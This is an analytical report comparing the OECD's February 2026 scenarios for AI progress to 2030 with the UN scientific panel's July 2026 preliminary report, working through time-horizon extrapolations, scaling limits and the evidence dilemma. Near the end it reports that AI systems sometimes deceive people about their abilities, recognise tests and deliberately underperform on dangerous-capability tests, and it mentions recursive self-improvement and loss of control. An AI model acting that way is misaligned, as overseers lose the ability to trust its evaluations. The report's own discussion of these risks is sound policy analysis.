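Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the expert nominated by Russia. He said the expert had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which he saw as a potential conflict of interest. Relying on disclosure alone is a weakness because the resolution contains no procedure for deciding whether such a conflict is acceptable. The Assembly also voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one candidate without withholding support from the other 39.

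China wanted the Panel's new members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom asked them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Published procedures would help readers interpret any claim the Panel makes about the pace of AI progress. If the Panel gives a range, for example, readers need to know whether most members consider the whole range plausible or whether it is a compromise between two camps.

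The Panel's first report came on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the members were appointed and more than 21 months after governments agreed to create the Panel. At the doubling times the Panel reports, time horizons would have grown by a factor of between eight and roughly 40 over those 21 months.

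## The OECD's four scenarios for AI progress to 2030

The OECD published its scenarios on 3 February 2026 in the working paper by Hobbs and colleagues, the earliest of the six documents to make the pace of progress its main subject. Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios, from a plateau at roughly the level of 2025 to AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work by 2030, and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of them. They give no probabilities, but they include starting values and growth rates from which readers can work out when AI could do a month's work under each scenario.

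### How the authors built the scenarios

The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit drafted the paper with the organisation's AI division, using information available up to October 2025. Hobbs and colleagues combined a review of research, expert interviews, a projection of past trends and foresight methods: trend analysis, horizon scanning (looking for early signs of change), driver mapping (setting out the forces behind a trend) and technology road mapping (working out which advances have to come first). They don't publish the intermediate steps, so readers can't check why they arrived at four scenarios.

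The nine interviewees were specialists in computer science or robotics from Chile, Japan, Canada, the United States and Europe. Eight worked at universities, one (Jonas Sandbrink) at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI, and none at a company that builds it. The interviewers asked what AI would reliably do by 2030, what it would still fail at, and when, if ever, systems with little or no human input would outperform people at most relevant tasks. The Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the scenarios. Stuart Russell, one of the group's original co-chairs, was also an interviewee, so the review was not fully independent.

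The experts expected the fastest progress in mathematics, programming and computer-based assistants, where good training data exist and answers are easy to verify. They expected slower progress in robotics, creativity, long-range planning and open-ended social tasks. The International AI Safety Report 2026 drew on the work of Hobbs and colleagues, whom its writing team had advised.

### Whether larger training runs will keep paying off

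A language model stores what it learns in parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Over the past decade, developers have improved their models mainly by using more parameters, more training data and more computing power. Hobbs and colleagues cite yearly growth since 2010 of 2.4 times in parameters, 2.6 times in data and more than four times in computing power. Performance has risen predictably with size, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws, but this pattern might not continue. A model could also keep getting better at predicting its training text without becoming more useful.

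Two OpenAI models of 2025 show how hard it is to tell whether returns are falling. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged $150 per million output tokens (small chunks of text), against $10 for the older GPT-4o. Yet people comparing answers on the website LMArena did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. They didn't prefer GPT-5 either, although it did far better on difficult tests:

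| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics for school students (AIME) | 42% | 99.6% |
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 70% | 86% |
| Length of coding task completed 80% of the time | 2 minutes | 26 minutes |

Public disappointment with GPT-5 is weak evidence that scaling has stopped working. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that users may have disliked the model's reserved tone, and that most people don't need help with competition mathematics. They also point out that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train the model. GPT-5's low price may mean that it was not much larger than earlier models, though a company can set a low price for other reasons.

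### The limits on computing power, energy and data

Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates by Epoch AI that developers could keep increasing the computing power used in training runs about fourfold a year until 2030. The largest run would then use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's. It might need 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with about 20 for all data centres in the United States and an average of 477 for the whole country. To avoid overloading a local grid, developers could spread a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI expects power to begin limiting growth around 2030, with shortages of chips and data possible at about the same time or slightly later.

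Money could run out sooner. The cost of the computing power used to train a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.8 a year between 2015 and 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 170, turning a $100 million training run into a $17 billion one. Investors will pay such sums only if they expect the models to earn them back. The five US companies that spend most were on course to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, according to a projection cited by the OECD. This suggests confidence in further scaling, although some of the money pays for serving existing customers.

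Developers also use training data faster than people add text to the web. They can turn to video, audio or synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Synthetic data are most useful where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. Elsewhere they may be harmful, and the growing amount of AI-written text online could make future models worse. Data centres' use of water for cooling has also caused local disputes, and Google stopped building one in Chile over the issue. According to the paper, water is unlikely to be a lasting obstacle, because newer designs reuse it in a closed loop.

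### The growth of reasoning training

Since 2024, developers have increased the computing power used for reasoning training (the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models) much faster than the total used for all training. This can't continue indefinitely, because reasoning training is part of that total. Hobbs and colleagues expect reasoning training to approach the limit in 2026, after which its computing power could grow only about fourfold a year.

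Their growth figure is confusing because they give a rate of tenfold per year, but their chart extends a tenfold jump between o1 and o3, two OpenAI models released four months apart. Tenfold every four months is a thousandfold per year. If reasoning training used 1% of all the computing power used for training, it would take about five years to catch up with the total at the slower rate and only 10 months at the faster one. Unless its share was already large in 2025, reasoning training would plausibly reach a limit in 2026 only at the faster rate.

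The limit matters because some of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 may have come from a one-off expansion of a new method. Reasoning gains also seem to carry over to other subjects less well than gains from general training. Both are reasons to expect a slowdown, but better algorithms might compensate. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, though Hobbs and colleagues attribute only 5–40% of the performance gains in that period to algorithms and the rest to scale.

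Researchers disagree about whether algorithmic progress depends on scale. One analysis cited in the paper found that the most important recent ideas help little in small systems, so developers may need ever larger experiments to find the next ones. Another concluded that limits on computing power would not dramatically slow the search for new ideas. If the first analysis is right, a shortage of electricity would hold back both computing power and algorithmic progress.

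### AI that speeds up AI research

By late 2025, developers were already using AI to build AI. Hobbs and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose algorithms, a program scores them, and the models try to improve the best ones. It found better algorithms for several tasks, including some used in AI systems. Hobbs and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI wrote 29% of the Python code produced by US programmers in December 2024.

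Neither fact shows how much faster AI research became. A programmer may spend the time saved on checking the code, and the trials of coding assistants contradict each other. The two described earlier found a 26% gain and a 20% loss. The paper adds a third, in which developers finished tasks 30% faster and their code remained at least as easy to maintain.

Faster programming would also help only up to a point. A laboratory that writes the code for its experiments twice as quickly still has to wait for computers to run them, and the computers need electricity. Good ideas may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat the AI research feedback loop as one possible cause of acceleration, alongside continued scaling and new breakthroughs. They do not estimate the size of its effect, and they leave open whether it will speed up AI progress.

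### What AI can do in each scenario

If progress stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 are much like those of 2025, but better packaged. They know a great deal but still make things up, and they can do some university mathematics but lose track of longer tasks. People must write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the results. Companies keep finding new uses for existing AI. Hobbs and colleagues compare this future to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots.

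In the scenario where progress slows, AI assistants can still reason at a researcher's level in mathematics and science, and quickly finish well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, such as finding information across many websites. People define those tasks, give detailed guidance and review important decisions. Most robots stay in controlled places such as warehouses and laboratories. The historical parallel is antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly between the 1940s and the 1960s, before discovery slowed because the easy ones had been found.

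If progress continues, AI improves as remarkably from 2025 to 2030 as it did from 2020 to 2025. It can carry out many digital tasks that would take a professional about a month, such as a software project. People set the general direction and limits, and AI often works alone within them. It still can't learn continuously as people do, but frequent retraining and better storage of key facts come reasonably close to the same effect. Some robots handle complex tasks outside factories. The authors compare this progress to Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power roughly every two years for five decades.

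In the fastest scenario, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities. It pursues broad strategic goals, revises them when circumstances change, learns on the job and works with people where necessary. Robots do complex work in many industries, though most remain less capable than people except in roles they were designed for. The parallel for this scenario is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at an accelerating rate between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

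The authors also rate each scenario on the OECD capability indicators, where level 5 is roughly human ability:

| Scale | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
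| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

These ratings are judgements about imagined futures rather than calculations from trend lines. They are still useful to a labour ministry because, in all three futures where AI improves, it ends up closer to human ability in office work than in manual work.

Each scenario could come about in several ways. Progress might stall because of technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution or government policy. A government could reverse its own policy but not a technical limit, so two stalls with the same ratings might call for different responses.

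### Variants, including AGI and superintelligence

The main scenarios assume that AI's different abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues relax this assumption in eight variants, two for each scenario. If progress stalls, AI might still improve at narrow tasks such as coding, or become reliable enough to run simple errands on a computer. If progress slows, robots might be better than expected, or AI's social skills might be worse. If progress continues, AI might remain forgetful or have very limited physical abilities.

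Forgetful AI shows how one weakness can limit other abilities. Its ratings for memory, problem solving and social interaction are each one level lower than in the main scenario, with memory at 3 instead of 4. A system that can't remember what a client said last week will have trouble dealing with the client and working on the project.

The variant for artificial general intelligence (AGI) adds human-level physical skills to the fastest scenario, so it rates 5 on all nine scales. This is a demanding version of AGI. According to the paper, several leading developers instead define AGI as AI that can match or exceed people at most economically valuable work. A system might meet that definition without being able to do physical work such as repairing a roof.

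In the superintelligence variant, AI rises above level 5 on seven scales and reaches level 5 on the two physical ones. Hobbs and colleagues write that AI might exceed human ability by doing the same intellectual work as people but faster, more accurately or on a larger scale, or by doing kinds of intellectual work that people can't do at all. They argue that AI could use far more computation, data and memory than a human brain, but would probably first need to use computing power and data much more efficiently.

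The paper calls both variants "speculative", but its assessment of the evidence describes the capability levels in all the scenarios and variants, including superintelligence, as plausible by 2030. It doesn't discuss whether people could control such systems.

### The extrapolation in Annex D

To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues take METR's time horizons for seven kinds of task and extend them to mid-2030 under four assumptions:

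- **Stalls:** the horizon doubles once more and then stops.
- **Slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- **Continues:** the doubling time stays the same.
- **Accelerates:** each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The results below are for a 50% success rate:

| Kind of task | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
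| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over 1 month |
| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 1 day | Over 1 month | 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over 1 month |
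| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over 1 month |
| Autonomous driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The table has at least one mistake. For scientific questions, it gives a shorter horizon under steady progress than under slower progress, which is impossible from the same starting point. The entry under "Continues" should presumably be over a month as well. The annex text also misstates GPT-5's horizon for software as 217 minutes. The table's 137 minutes matches METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes, which someone probably misread as 217.

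Hobbs and colleagues count a day as 24 hours and a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. Doubling the 741 minutes for scientific questions, for example, gives 24.7 hours, which they list as one day. But METR measures how long people take to do the tasks, and people don't work around the clock. The 24 days for software engineering amount to 576 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work. A reader who takes "24 days" to mean a little over a working month will badly underestimate how much work the scenario implies.

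The OECD stops at one month because it thinks time horizons are no longer a useful measure beyond that point. This is sensible, but it means that the fastest scenario has the same entry for six of the seven kinds of task. The table can't show whether AI in that scenario is slightly or far more advanced in 2030 than in the scenario before it.

### When AI could do a month's work

The paper's chart for software engineering uses a success rate of 80%, which is closer to what an employer would want than 50%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, starts the projection at 26 minutes, and the doubling time is seven months. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. The number of doublings needed is

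log₂(10,020 / 26) ≈ 8.6

Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives a wait of about 60 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 34 months if each takes four. For the 50% success rate, the same calculation starts at 137 minutes and requires 6.2 doublings.

| Target | Success rate | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 80% | August 2030 | June 2028 |
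| A working month (167 hours) | 50% | March 2029 | August 2027 |
| A calendar month (730 hours) | 80% | November 2031 | March 2029 |
| A calendar month (730 hours) | 50% | June 2030 | May 2028 |

The dates differ by more than four years, even though every row is about "month-long tasks" and starts from the same model. The doubling time has the largest effect, up to 32 months. Defining a month as 730 hours instead of 167 adds 15 months at the slower rate, and requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about 17 months.

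Under the paper's other assumptions, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month, with 80% reliability, in early 2029 if progress accelerates and in about 2042 if it slows. If progress stalls, the longest tasks AI could complete at that reliability would never exceed 52 minutes.

A steady four-month doubling would reach the target in June 2028, about seven months before the paper's scenario of accelerating progress. That scenario starts with a seven-month doubling and would not overtake the steady four-month trend until the end of 2029. Hobbs and colleagues chose the slower of METR's two rates, which comes from the longer series. This is a reasonable way to avoid reading too much into a short run of data, but if the faster rate was real, their "Progress Continues" scenario describes a slowdown.

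The acceleration scenario has a further oddity. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total for all future doublings is finite:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

The horizon would become infinite in June 2031. No real trend can do this, so the formula can describe at most a few years. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary and show how much depends on it:

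| Change in each doubling time | When AI would reach the level of the fastest scenario |
|---|---|
| 30% shorter | 2027 |
| 10% shorter | 2030 |
| 3% shorter | 2034 |
| No change | 2037 |

They don't state which horizon they equate with that level, but if the horizon doubles every seven months, reaching it in 2037 would take about 20 doublings from GPT-5, a millionfold increase. At 80% reliability, that means tasks that would take one person more than 200 years of full-time work. The dates in this table therefore refer to a far higher bar than a month's work. The dates also assume that growth can continue beyond 2030, when the authors expect energy shortages to make it less likely.

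### Can none of the scenarios be discounted?

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". This is a modest claim, because a scenario would be unsafe to discount whether its chance were 5% or 60%, but a government should prepare very differently in those two cases.

The arguments in the paper are also less evenly balanced than its conclusion. The paper says that some advances in algorithms are likely by 2030, and that even disappointing returns from scaling and reasoning training are likely to bring some improvement. If both statements are right, a complete plateau is unlikely. When asked what level of performance they expected in 2030, the experts gave answers that matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, though all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included superintelligence in that range,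 while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

One argument for leaving out probabilities is that the experts have little confidence in their own predictions. Numbers from nine people who disagree widely could look far more precise than they are, and officials might plan only for the scenario with the highest probability. AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month, with 80% reliability, in 2042 under the Slows scenario and in 2030 under Continues, so even the experts' central expectation leaves room for very different policies. The four scenarios also don't cover every possibility, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. For example, AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop.

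The UK made the same choice in June 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves estimates of likelihood out of scope. Officials argue that scenarios suit "deep uncertainty", in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data or calculation can't resolve it. Policymakers can instead test a plan against several futures and see where it fails. The five British scenarios exclude UK government intervention so that officials can add their own policy and study its effect. Such a test is harder to interpret with the OECD's scenarios, because policy is already a possible cause of a slowdown or an acceleration in them.

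But data can reduce uncertainty about AI without removing it. The Government Office for Science groups its scenarios under three technological paths, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. It has no path in which progress stalls, although the OECD paper had called that plausible four months earlier, and its first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. By leaving out a stall, British officials made a judgement about likelihood without attaching a number to it.

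Probabilities matter most for expensive measures that help in only one scenario. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if AI progress accelerates, but achieve nothing otherwise. It is a good investment only if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. The OECD paper is compatible with a chance above or below that. A government can adopt measures that help in every scenario, such as hiring staff who can test AI systems, without settling how likely acceleration is, though it still has to decide how much to spend on them.

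The OECD asked interviewees when AI might exceed human performance with little human input, but the paper includes no dates from their answers. The OECD could have published all nine answers, with names removed, to show the spread and the middle. It could also have asked for the probability that the 80% horizon in mid-2030 would be below an hour, between an hour and a working month, or longer. Those ranges cover every possible result, and someone could later score the forecasts. The OECD had already planned a forecasting exercise of this type with Hypermind in 2024.

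Even without probabilities, scenarios are more useful if they include signs of which one is under way. CFG, a European think tank, dates some events in its own plateau scenario, such as a shift to smaller, cheaper models by 2027. Hobbs and colleagues don't list such signs, but their extrapolation implies one, because the software horizon at 50% reliability never exceeds 274 minutes if progress stalls. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would pass that limit in March 2026. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was already slightly above it.

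### Later OECD papers

The OECD does not appear to have revised the scenarios since February 2026. It continued to publish on AI into October, when it released the proceedings of a Madrid conference on AI in healthcare. Several of its other AI papers deal with work. Its measure of how exposed occupations are to AI uses the existing capability indicators, and *Skills in the AI age* (2026) covers changing demand for skills. *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (2026) finds that governments mostly handle AI at work through existing labour policies instead of new ones written for AI.

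The OECD has also published a newer projection to 2030, but it covers AI adoption rather than AI progress. According to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026), 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52% of those with at least 250. By 2030, the rate among large firms could be nearly 80% higher than the average. The projection fits all four scenarios, since firms could keep adopting today's AI even if the technology stopped improving.

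## The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026

On 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue, the UN released the *Preliminary Report* of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The report's main finding on speed is that the improvement of AI capabilities "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". The evidence that progress has not slowed is good. The evidence of acceleration comes almost entirely from two research groups, METR and Epoch AI, and the *Preliminary Report* expresses more confidence in that evidence in some passages than in others.

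The panel's 40 members first met in March 2026, then held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Co-chair Maria Ressa said at the launch that they wrote the report in about a month and a half and that its figures run through May, according to an automatic UN transcript. The report has 386 references and covers seven subject areas, so only about four pages are specifically about the state and direction of the technology.

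### How the wording varies

The claim about acceleration appears in several places, with different degrees of caution:

| Place in the report | Wording | Qualification | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | "rapid, and in some areas accelerating, progress" | Some areas only | None |
| Case for acting now | "Empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities" | None | METR's paper on time horizons |
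| Findings on AI science | "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating" | "Potentially" | Epoch AI and METR |
| Heading of a chart | Capabilities improved "nearly twice as fast since April 2024" | None | Epoch AI |

The word "potentially" fits the evidence for acceleration, because the measurements are few and the most recent ones are the least certain. An official who reads only the case for acting now would think that acceleration was settled.

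In the executive summary, the United Nations Panel also expects AI agents to "soon" complete software tasks that take people days or weeks, if time horizons keep doubling every four to seven months. "Days or weeks" covers a wide range. At those rates, moving from eight-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks would take 2.3 doublings, or nine to 16 months, and reaching tasks that take a working month would take another eight to 14 months.

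Some of the urgency comes from the speed of adoption. The Panel contrasts ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, with the World Wide Web, which took about 15 years to reach a billion. The comparison is uneven because the Web's threshold is ten times higher and ChatGPT spread over the existing internet. A fairer comparison would still show AI spreading faster, since over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. But people can adopt a technology quickly whether or not it is improving.

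### Where the evidence of acceleration comes from

Most of the evidence is in two charts. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models gained 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards. The Panel credits both charts to a single Epoch AI web page, so Epoch AI apparently made the before-and-after comparison of doubling times, using data METR collected. For the sentence about potential acceleration, the Panel cites Epoch AI's April 2026 post "Have AI capabilities accelerated?" and METR's time horizon page of 8 May.

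The Panel's chart of benchmark scores and its charts of company spending and revenue also come from Epoch AI, so every chart in the report that tracks AI progress or investment over time has the same source.

The two measures provide some check on each other. METR times people on software tasks, while Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks, so a flaw in one method need not affect the other. Both point to a change in 2024, but the dates are six months apart, and neither came from a prediction made in advance.

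It helps to work out how much progress the apparent acceleration accounts for. Between October 2024 and May 2026, a period of 19 months, time horizons would have grown by these factors:

- at the old rate, 2^(19/6.6), or about 7 times
- at the new rate, 2^(19/4.6), or about 18 times

The new rate gives a horizon about 2.4 times as long. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, for which the upper end of METR's 95% confidence interval is 11 times the lower end. A trend line through many models is more reliable than the estimate for any one model, but METR concedes that its estimates of task length may contain consistent errors, and these could produce much of a 2.4-fold difference.

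The same calculation gives a clearer result for the index. In the 25 months from April 2024 to May 2026, the best models would have gained about 32 points at the new rate and 17 at the old one, a difference of about a year of progress at the new rate. A few badly timed tasks are less likely to explain this difference, but it depends on the slope of the earlier period, which includes the index values from before 2023 that Epoch AI treats with caution.

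The claim that progress has not slowed requires much less precise measurement, because AI could have stalled since 2024 only if both measures were badly wrong in the same direction.

#### Benchmarks, cyberattacks and money

Large benchmark gains are strong signs of rapid progress on difficult questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel charts how the best scores rose between 2024 and 2026 but doesn't compare the pace in different periods. The results therefore support its claim that progress is fast more strongly than its claim that progress may be accelerating.

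The Panel also compares AI progress with expert forecasts, reporting that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. Its source is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author, Yoshua Bengio, is the Panel's other co-chair. This missed forecast is a reason not to assume that a cautious forecast is the safe one, though a miss in one subject doesn't prove that experts underestimate AI in general.

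The best evidence from outside METR and Epoch AI concerns cybersecurity. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce known software flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The Panel gives no reference for these scores. It also reports that fixes for security bugs in Mozilla's Firefox browser rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after Mozilla began using advanced models. The number of fixes depends on how much work Mozilla put into the search as well as on how good the models were.

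Spending and revenue are even weaker evidence. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure rose from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026, and the annualised revenue of leading AI companies rose from about $2 billion to more than $70 billion. The spending makes larger models possible but does not guarantee that they will be better. The revenue could grow for some time through wider use of existing models.

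### AI that helps to build AI

Unlike the Advisory Body, the Panel discusses the AI research feedback loop directly. It gives three pieces of evidence, and they measure different things.

RE-Bench is a set of AI research engineering tasks. The United Nations Panel reports that AI agents outperform human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but that the agents' success rates fall on eight-hour tasks. MLE-Bench uses real tasks from data science competitions, and the Panel reports "steadily improving results" without giving a score. The Panel cites 2025 conference papers for both benchmarks and argues that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", because AI has improved since then.

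That is a reasonable inference about newer models taking the same tests, but it is less safe as a claim about research. The Panel warns elsewhere that models can memorise published solutions, which may well exist for the competition tasks. A score inflated by memorisation would not be a lower bound on what AI can do on a new problem. The drop at eight hours is another reason for caution, since a research project takes weeks or months and includes choosing the question.

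The third piece of evidence is that "AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". The only reference is a blog post of 22 April 2026 by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about Google's cloud conference. The figure presumably describes Google alone, though the Panel applies it to AI developers in general. Other companies may have similar or higher shares, but this source can't establish that.

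Even a correct industry-wide figure would not show how much faster research had become. Suppose that programming takes up a share f of a research team's time and that AI makes programming s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If programming takes 40% of a project's time and AI doubles its speed, the project goes 1.25 times as fast. If AI made programming instantaneous, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. Neither calculation uses the share of code that AI writes.

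Under the formula, better programming tools alone give a limited gain, because once programming takes almost no time, improving them further adds almost nothing. Progress would keep accelerating in a self-reinforcing loop only if AI also took over the rest of the work, such as designing experiments and interpreting results, and if each new system sped up research enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. Results on longer and less clearly defined tasks would therefore be more informative than the share of code.

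The Panel writes that AI's role in coding "creates a feedback loop that some forecasters expect will accelerate capability advances". It presents only the loop as fact, and it doesn't name the forecasters or say when they expect the acceleration. It adds that faster advances would make loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them.

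At the launch, Bengio said that if AI becomes as good as the best human AI researchers, a company could run millions of copies of it. Those copies would design a better system than people could, and that system would design the next one. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was "just one plausible scenario". He said some people in AI companies thought it might be 18 months to two years away, or in the first half of 2028, but that he was agnostic about this himself.

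He also suggested that a continuing rise in the number of lines of code written by AI could take the world there. This trend is hard to extrapolate, like scores on a benchmark close to saturation, because a share that has reached 75% can rise by only 25 points. AI could also write all of a company's code while people still made every important research decision.

Outsiders have trouble settling the matter because the relevant data are private. Bengio pointed out that companies use internal models that nobody else can access. Measuring the loop would require companies to disclose how long comparable research projects took with and without AI, and how much computing power each used.

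### The three future stages

The Panel describes the future of AI in three stages and gives no dates for any of them:

| Stage | What the Panel expects | Related evidence in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Larger foundation models, widespread use of reasoning models, early agents doing real-world tasks | Reasoning models and agents are already in use |
| Medium-term | World models, coordinated networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, mature tools for interpreting AI, established governance | Governance and interpretation tools currently lag behind capabilities |
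| Long-term | Self-organising and self-improving agents, "exponential acceleration of the technology", AI as an economic actor, convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology | Research benchmarks and AI-written code |

World models are systems that learn by observing and interacting, so that they can simulate what might happen next. The Panel thinks they will be able to reason about cause and effect.

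Much of the short-term stage describes mid-2026. The medium-term stage optimistically assumes that tools for understanding AI will mature and governments will establish rules before agents begin to improve themselves. Elsewhere, the Panel finds that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. If that continued, self-improving agents could arrive before those tools and rules. The forecasts Bengio mentioned would leave governments less than two years to complete the medium-term stage.

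"Exponential acceleration" is unclear. If it means exponential growth, the long-term stage would add nothing new, because the time horizon already grows exponentially. The Panel probably means something stronger, such as doubling times that keep getting shorter, but it doesn't say so. No one could test the prediction without also knowing which measure it refers to.

#### What supports the long-term stage

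The Panel doesn't cite a source for any of the three stages. The sentence just before them cites *AI Horizons*, a study published by the AI Alliance Network in November 2025. Its organisers asked over 270 AI researchers from 36 countries what AI would look like in ten years, through 21 foresight sessions and 32 in-depth interviews. If the stages also come from this study, they summarise expert opinion about the years to around 2035, from a larger group than the OECD's nine interviewees. However, the Panel doesn't report how many of the researchers expected self-improving agents.

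The rest of the support is indirect. Measured progress has been rapid, AI already does some research engineering, and there is a plausible mechanism by which better AI could speed up its own development. This is enough to justify taking self-improvement seriously, but not to justify listing it as the stage that follows the others without mentioning that it might not happen. The chapter's summary goes further and describes the field as advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems".

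In the same pages, however, the Panel writes that a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data hampers steady progress. It also lists reliability, work in the physical world, complex projects with many steps, and factual accuracy among AI's remaining weaknesses. Factual accuracy is difficult because language models learn ways of transforming sentences, such as replacing one person's name with another, and far more of these transformations keep a sentence fluent than keep it true.

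An agent that improved other AI systems would need to overcome several of these weaknesses, since a false result early in a long project can ruin everything built on it. Shortages of energy and data might also slow it down. But the Panel gives no figures for either and doesn't estimate when they would become a limit, whereas Hobbs and colleagues reported an estimate of around 2030 for electricity. The Panel also doesn't explain how a shortage can be hampering progress while progress may be accelerating. Both could be true if progress would otherwise have been faster still, or if the shortage has yet to have its main effect.

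### The evidence dilemma

The Panel's main idea about how governments should think about speed is the evidence dilemma. Governments that act now do so without a sufficient scientific basis, but if they wait for better evidence, it may arrive too late for them to intervene. The Panel takes this idea from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Bengio had a leading role in both reports, so they should not count as two separate judgements on this point.

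A simple inequality shows how the dilemma depends on the pace of progress. Suppose that a study takes E months, that governments then need G months to act, and that a serious harm is H months away. Waiting for the study is safe only if

E + G < H

Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years. The UN took more than 21 months to get from the agreement to create the Panel to the Panel's first report. With these as rough values for E and G, waiting would be safe only if the harm were at least 33 to 45 months away. Faster AI progress shortens the time until harm (H) but leaves E and G much the same.

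Why does evidence take so long, and why is it often unreliable? The Panel gives six reasons:

- Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose most of what they share with governments.
- Models may have memorised the answers to public tests.
- More and more tests have become too easy.
- AI systems sometimes deceive people about what they know, plan or can do.
- Models may recognise when someone is testing them.
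- Agents act for long periods, use tools and interact with each other, which older tests do not cover.

These problems distort estimates of pace in different directions. Memorised answers make AI look more capable than it is. Tests that are too easy hide improvement, as do models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A constant error would not change the measured pace, but the Panel says models are getting better at recognising tests, so the error may grow as they improve.

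The members call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". They suggest realistic tests in which agents carry out tasks, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring of AI systems after release. All three could reduce E, though the Panel warns that realistic tests cost more than quizzes and that few organisations have invested enough in them.

Governments can also act too early. Ressa acknowledged this at the launch, saying that policy fails both when governments wait for evidence and when they act without it. Bengio answered that governments should choose measures that work in every plausible scenario. That is good advice where such measures exist, but it doesn't help officials decide whether to adopt expensive measures that are worthwhile only if progress is fast.

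### Gaps and planned briefs

The Panel lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions:

- economic growth and productivity
- jobs
- the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- environmental effects
- the global supply chain for AI
- the effectiveness of existing rules and standards
- effects on individuals and societies

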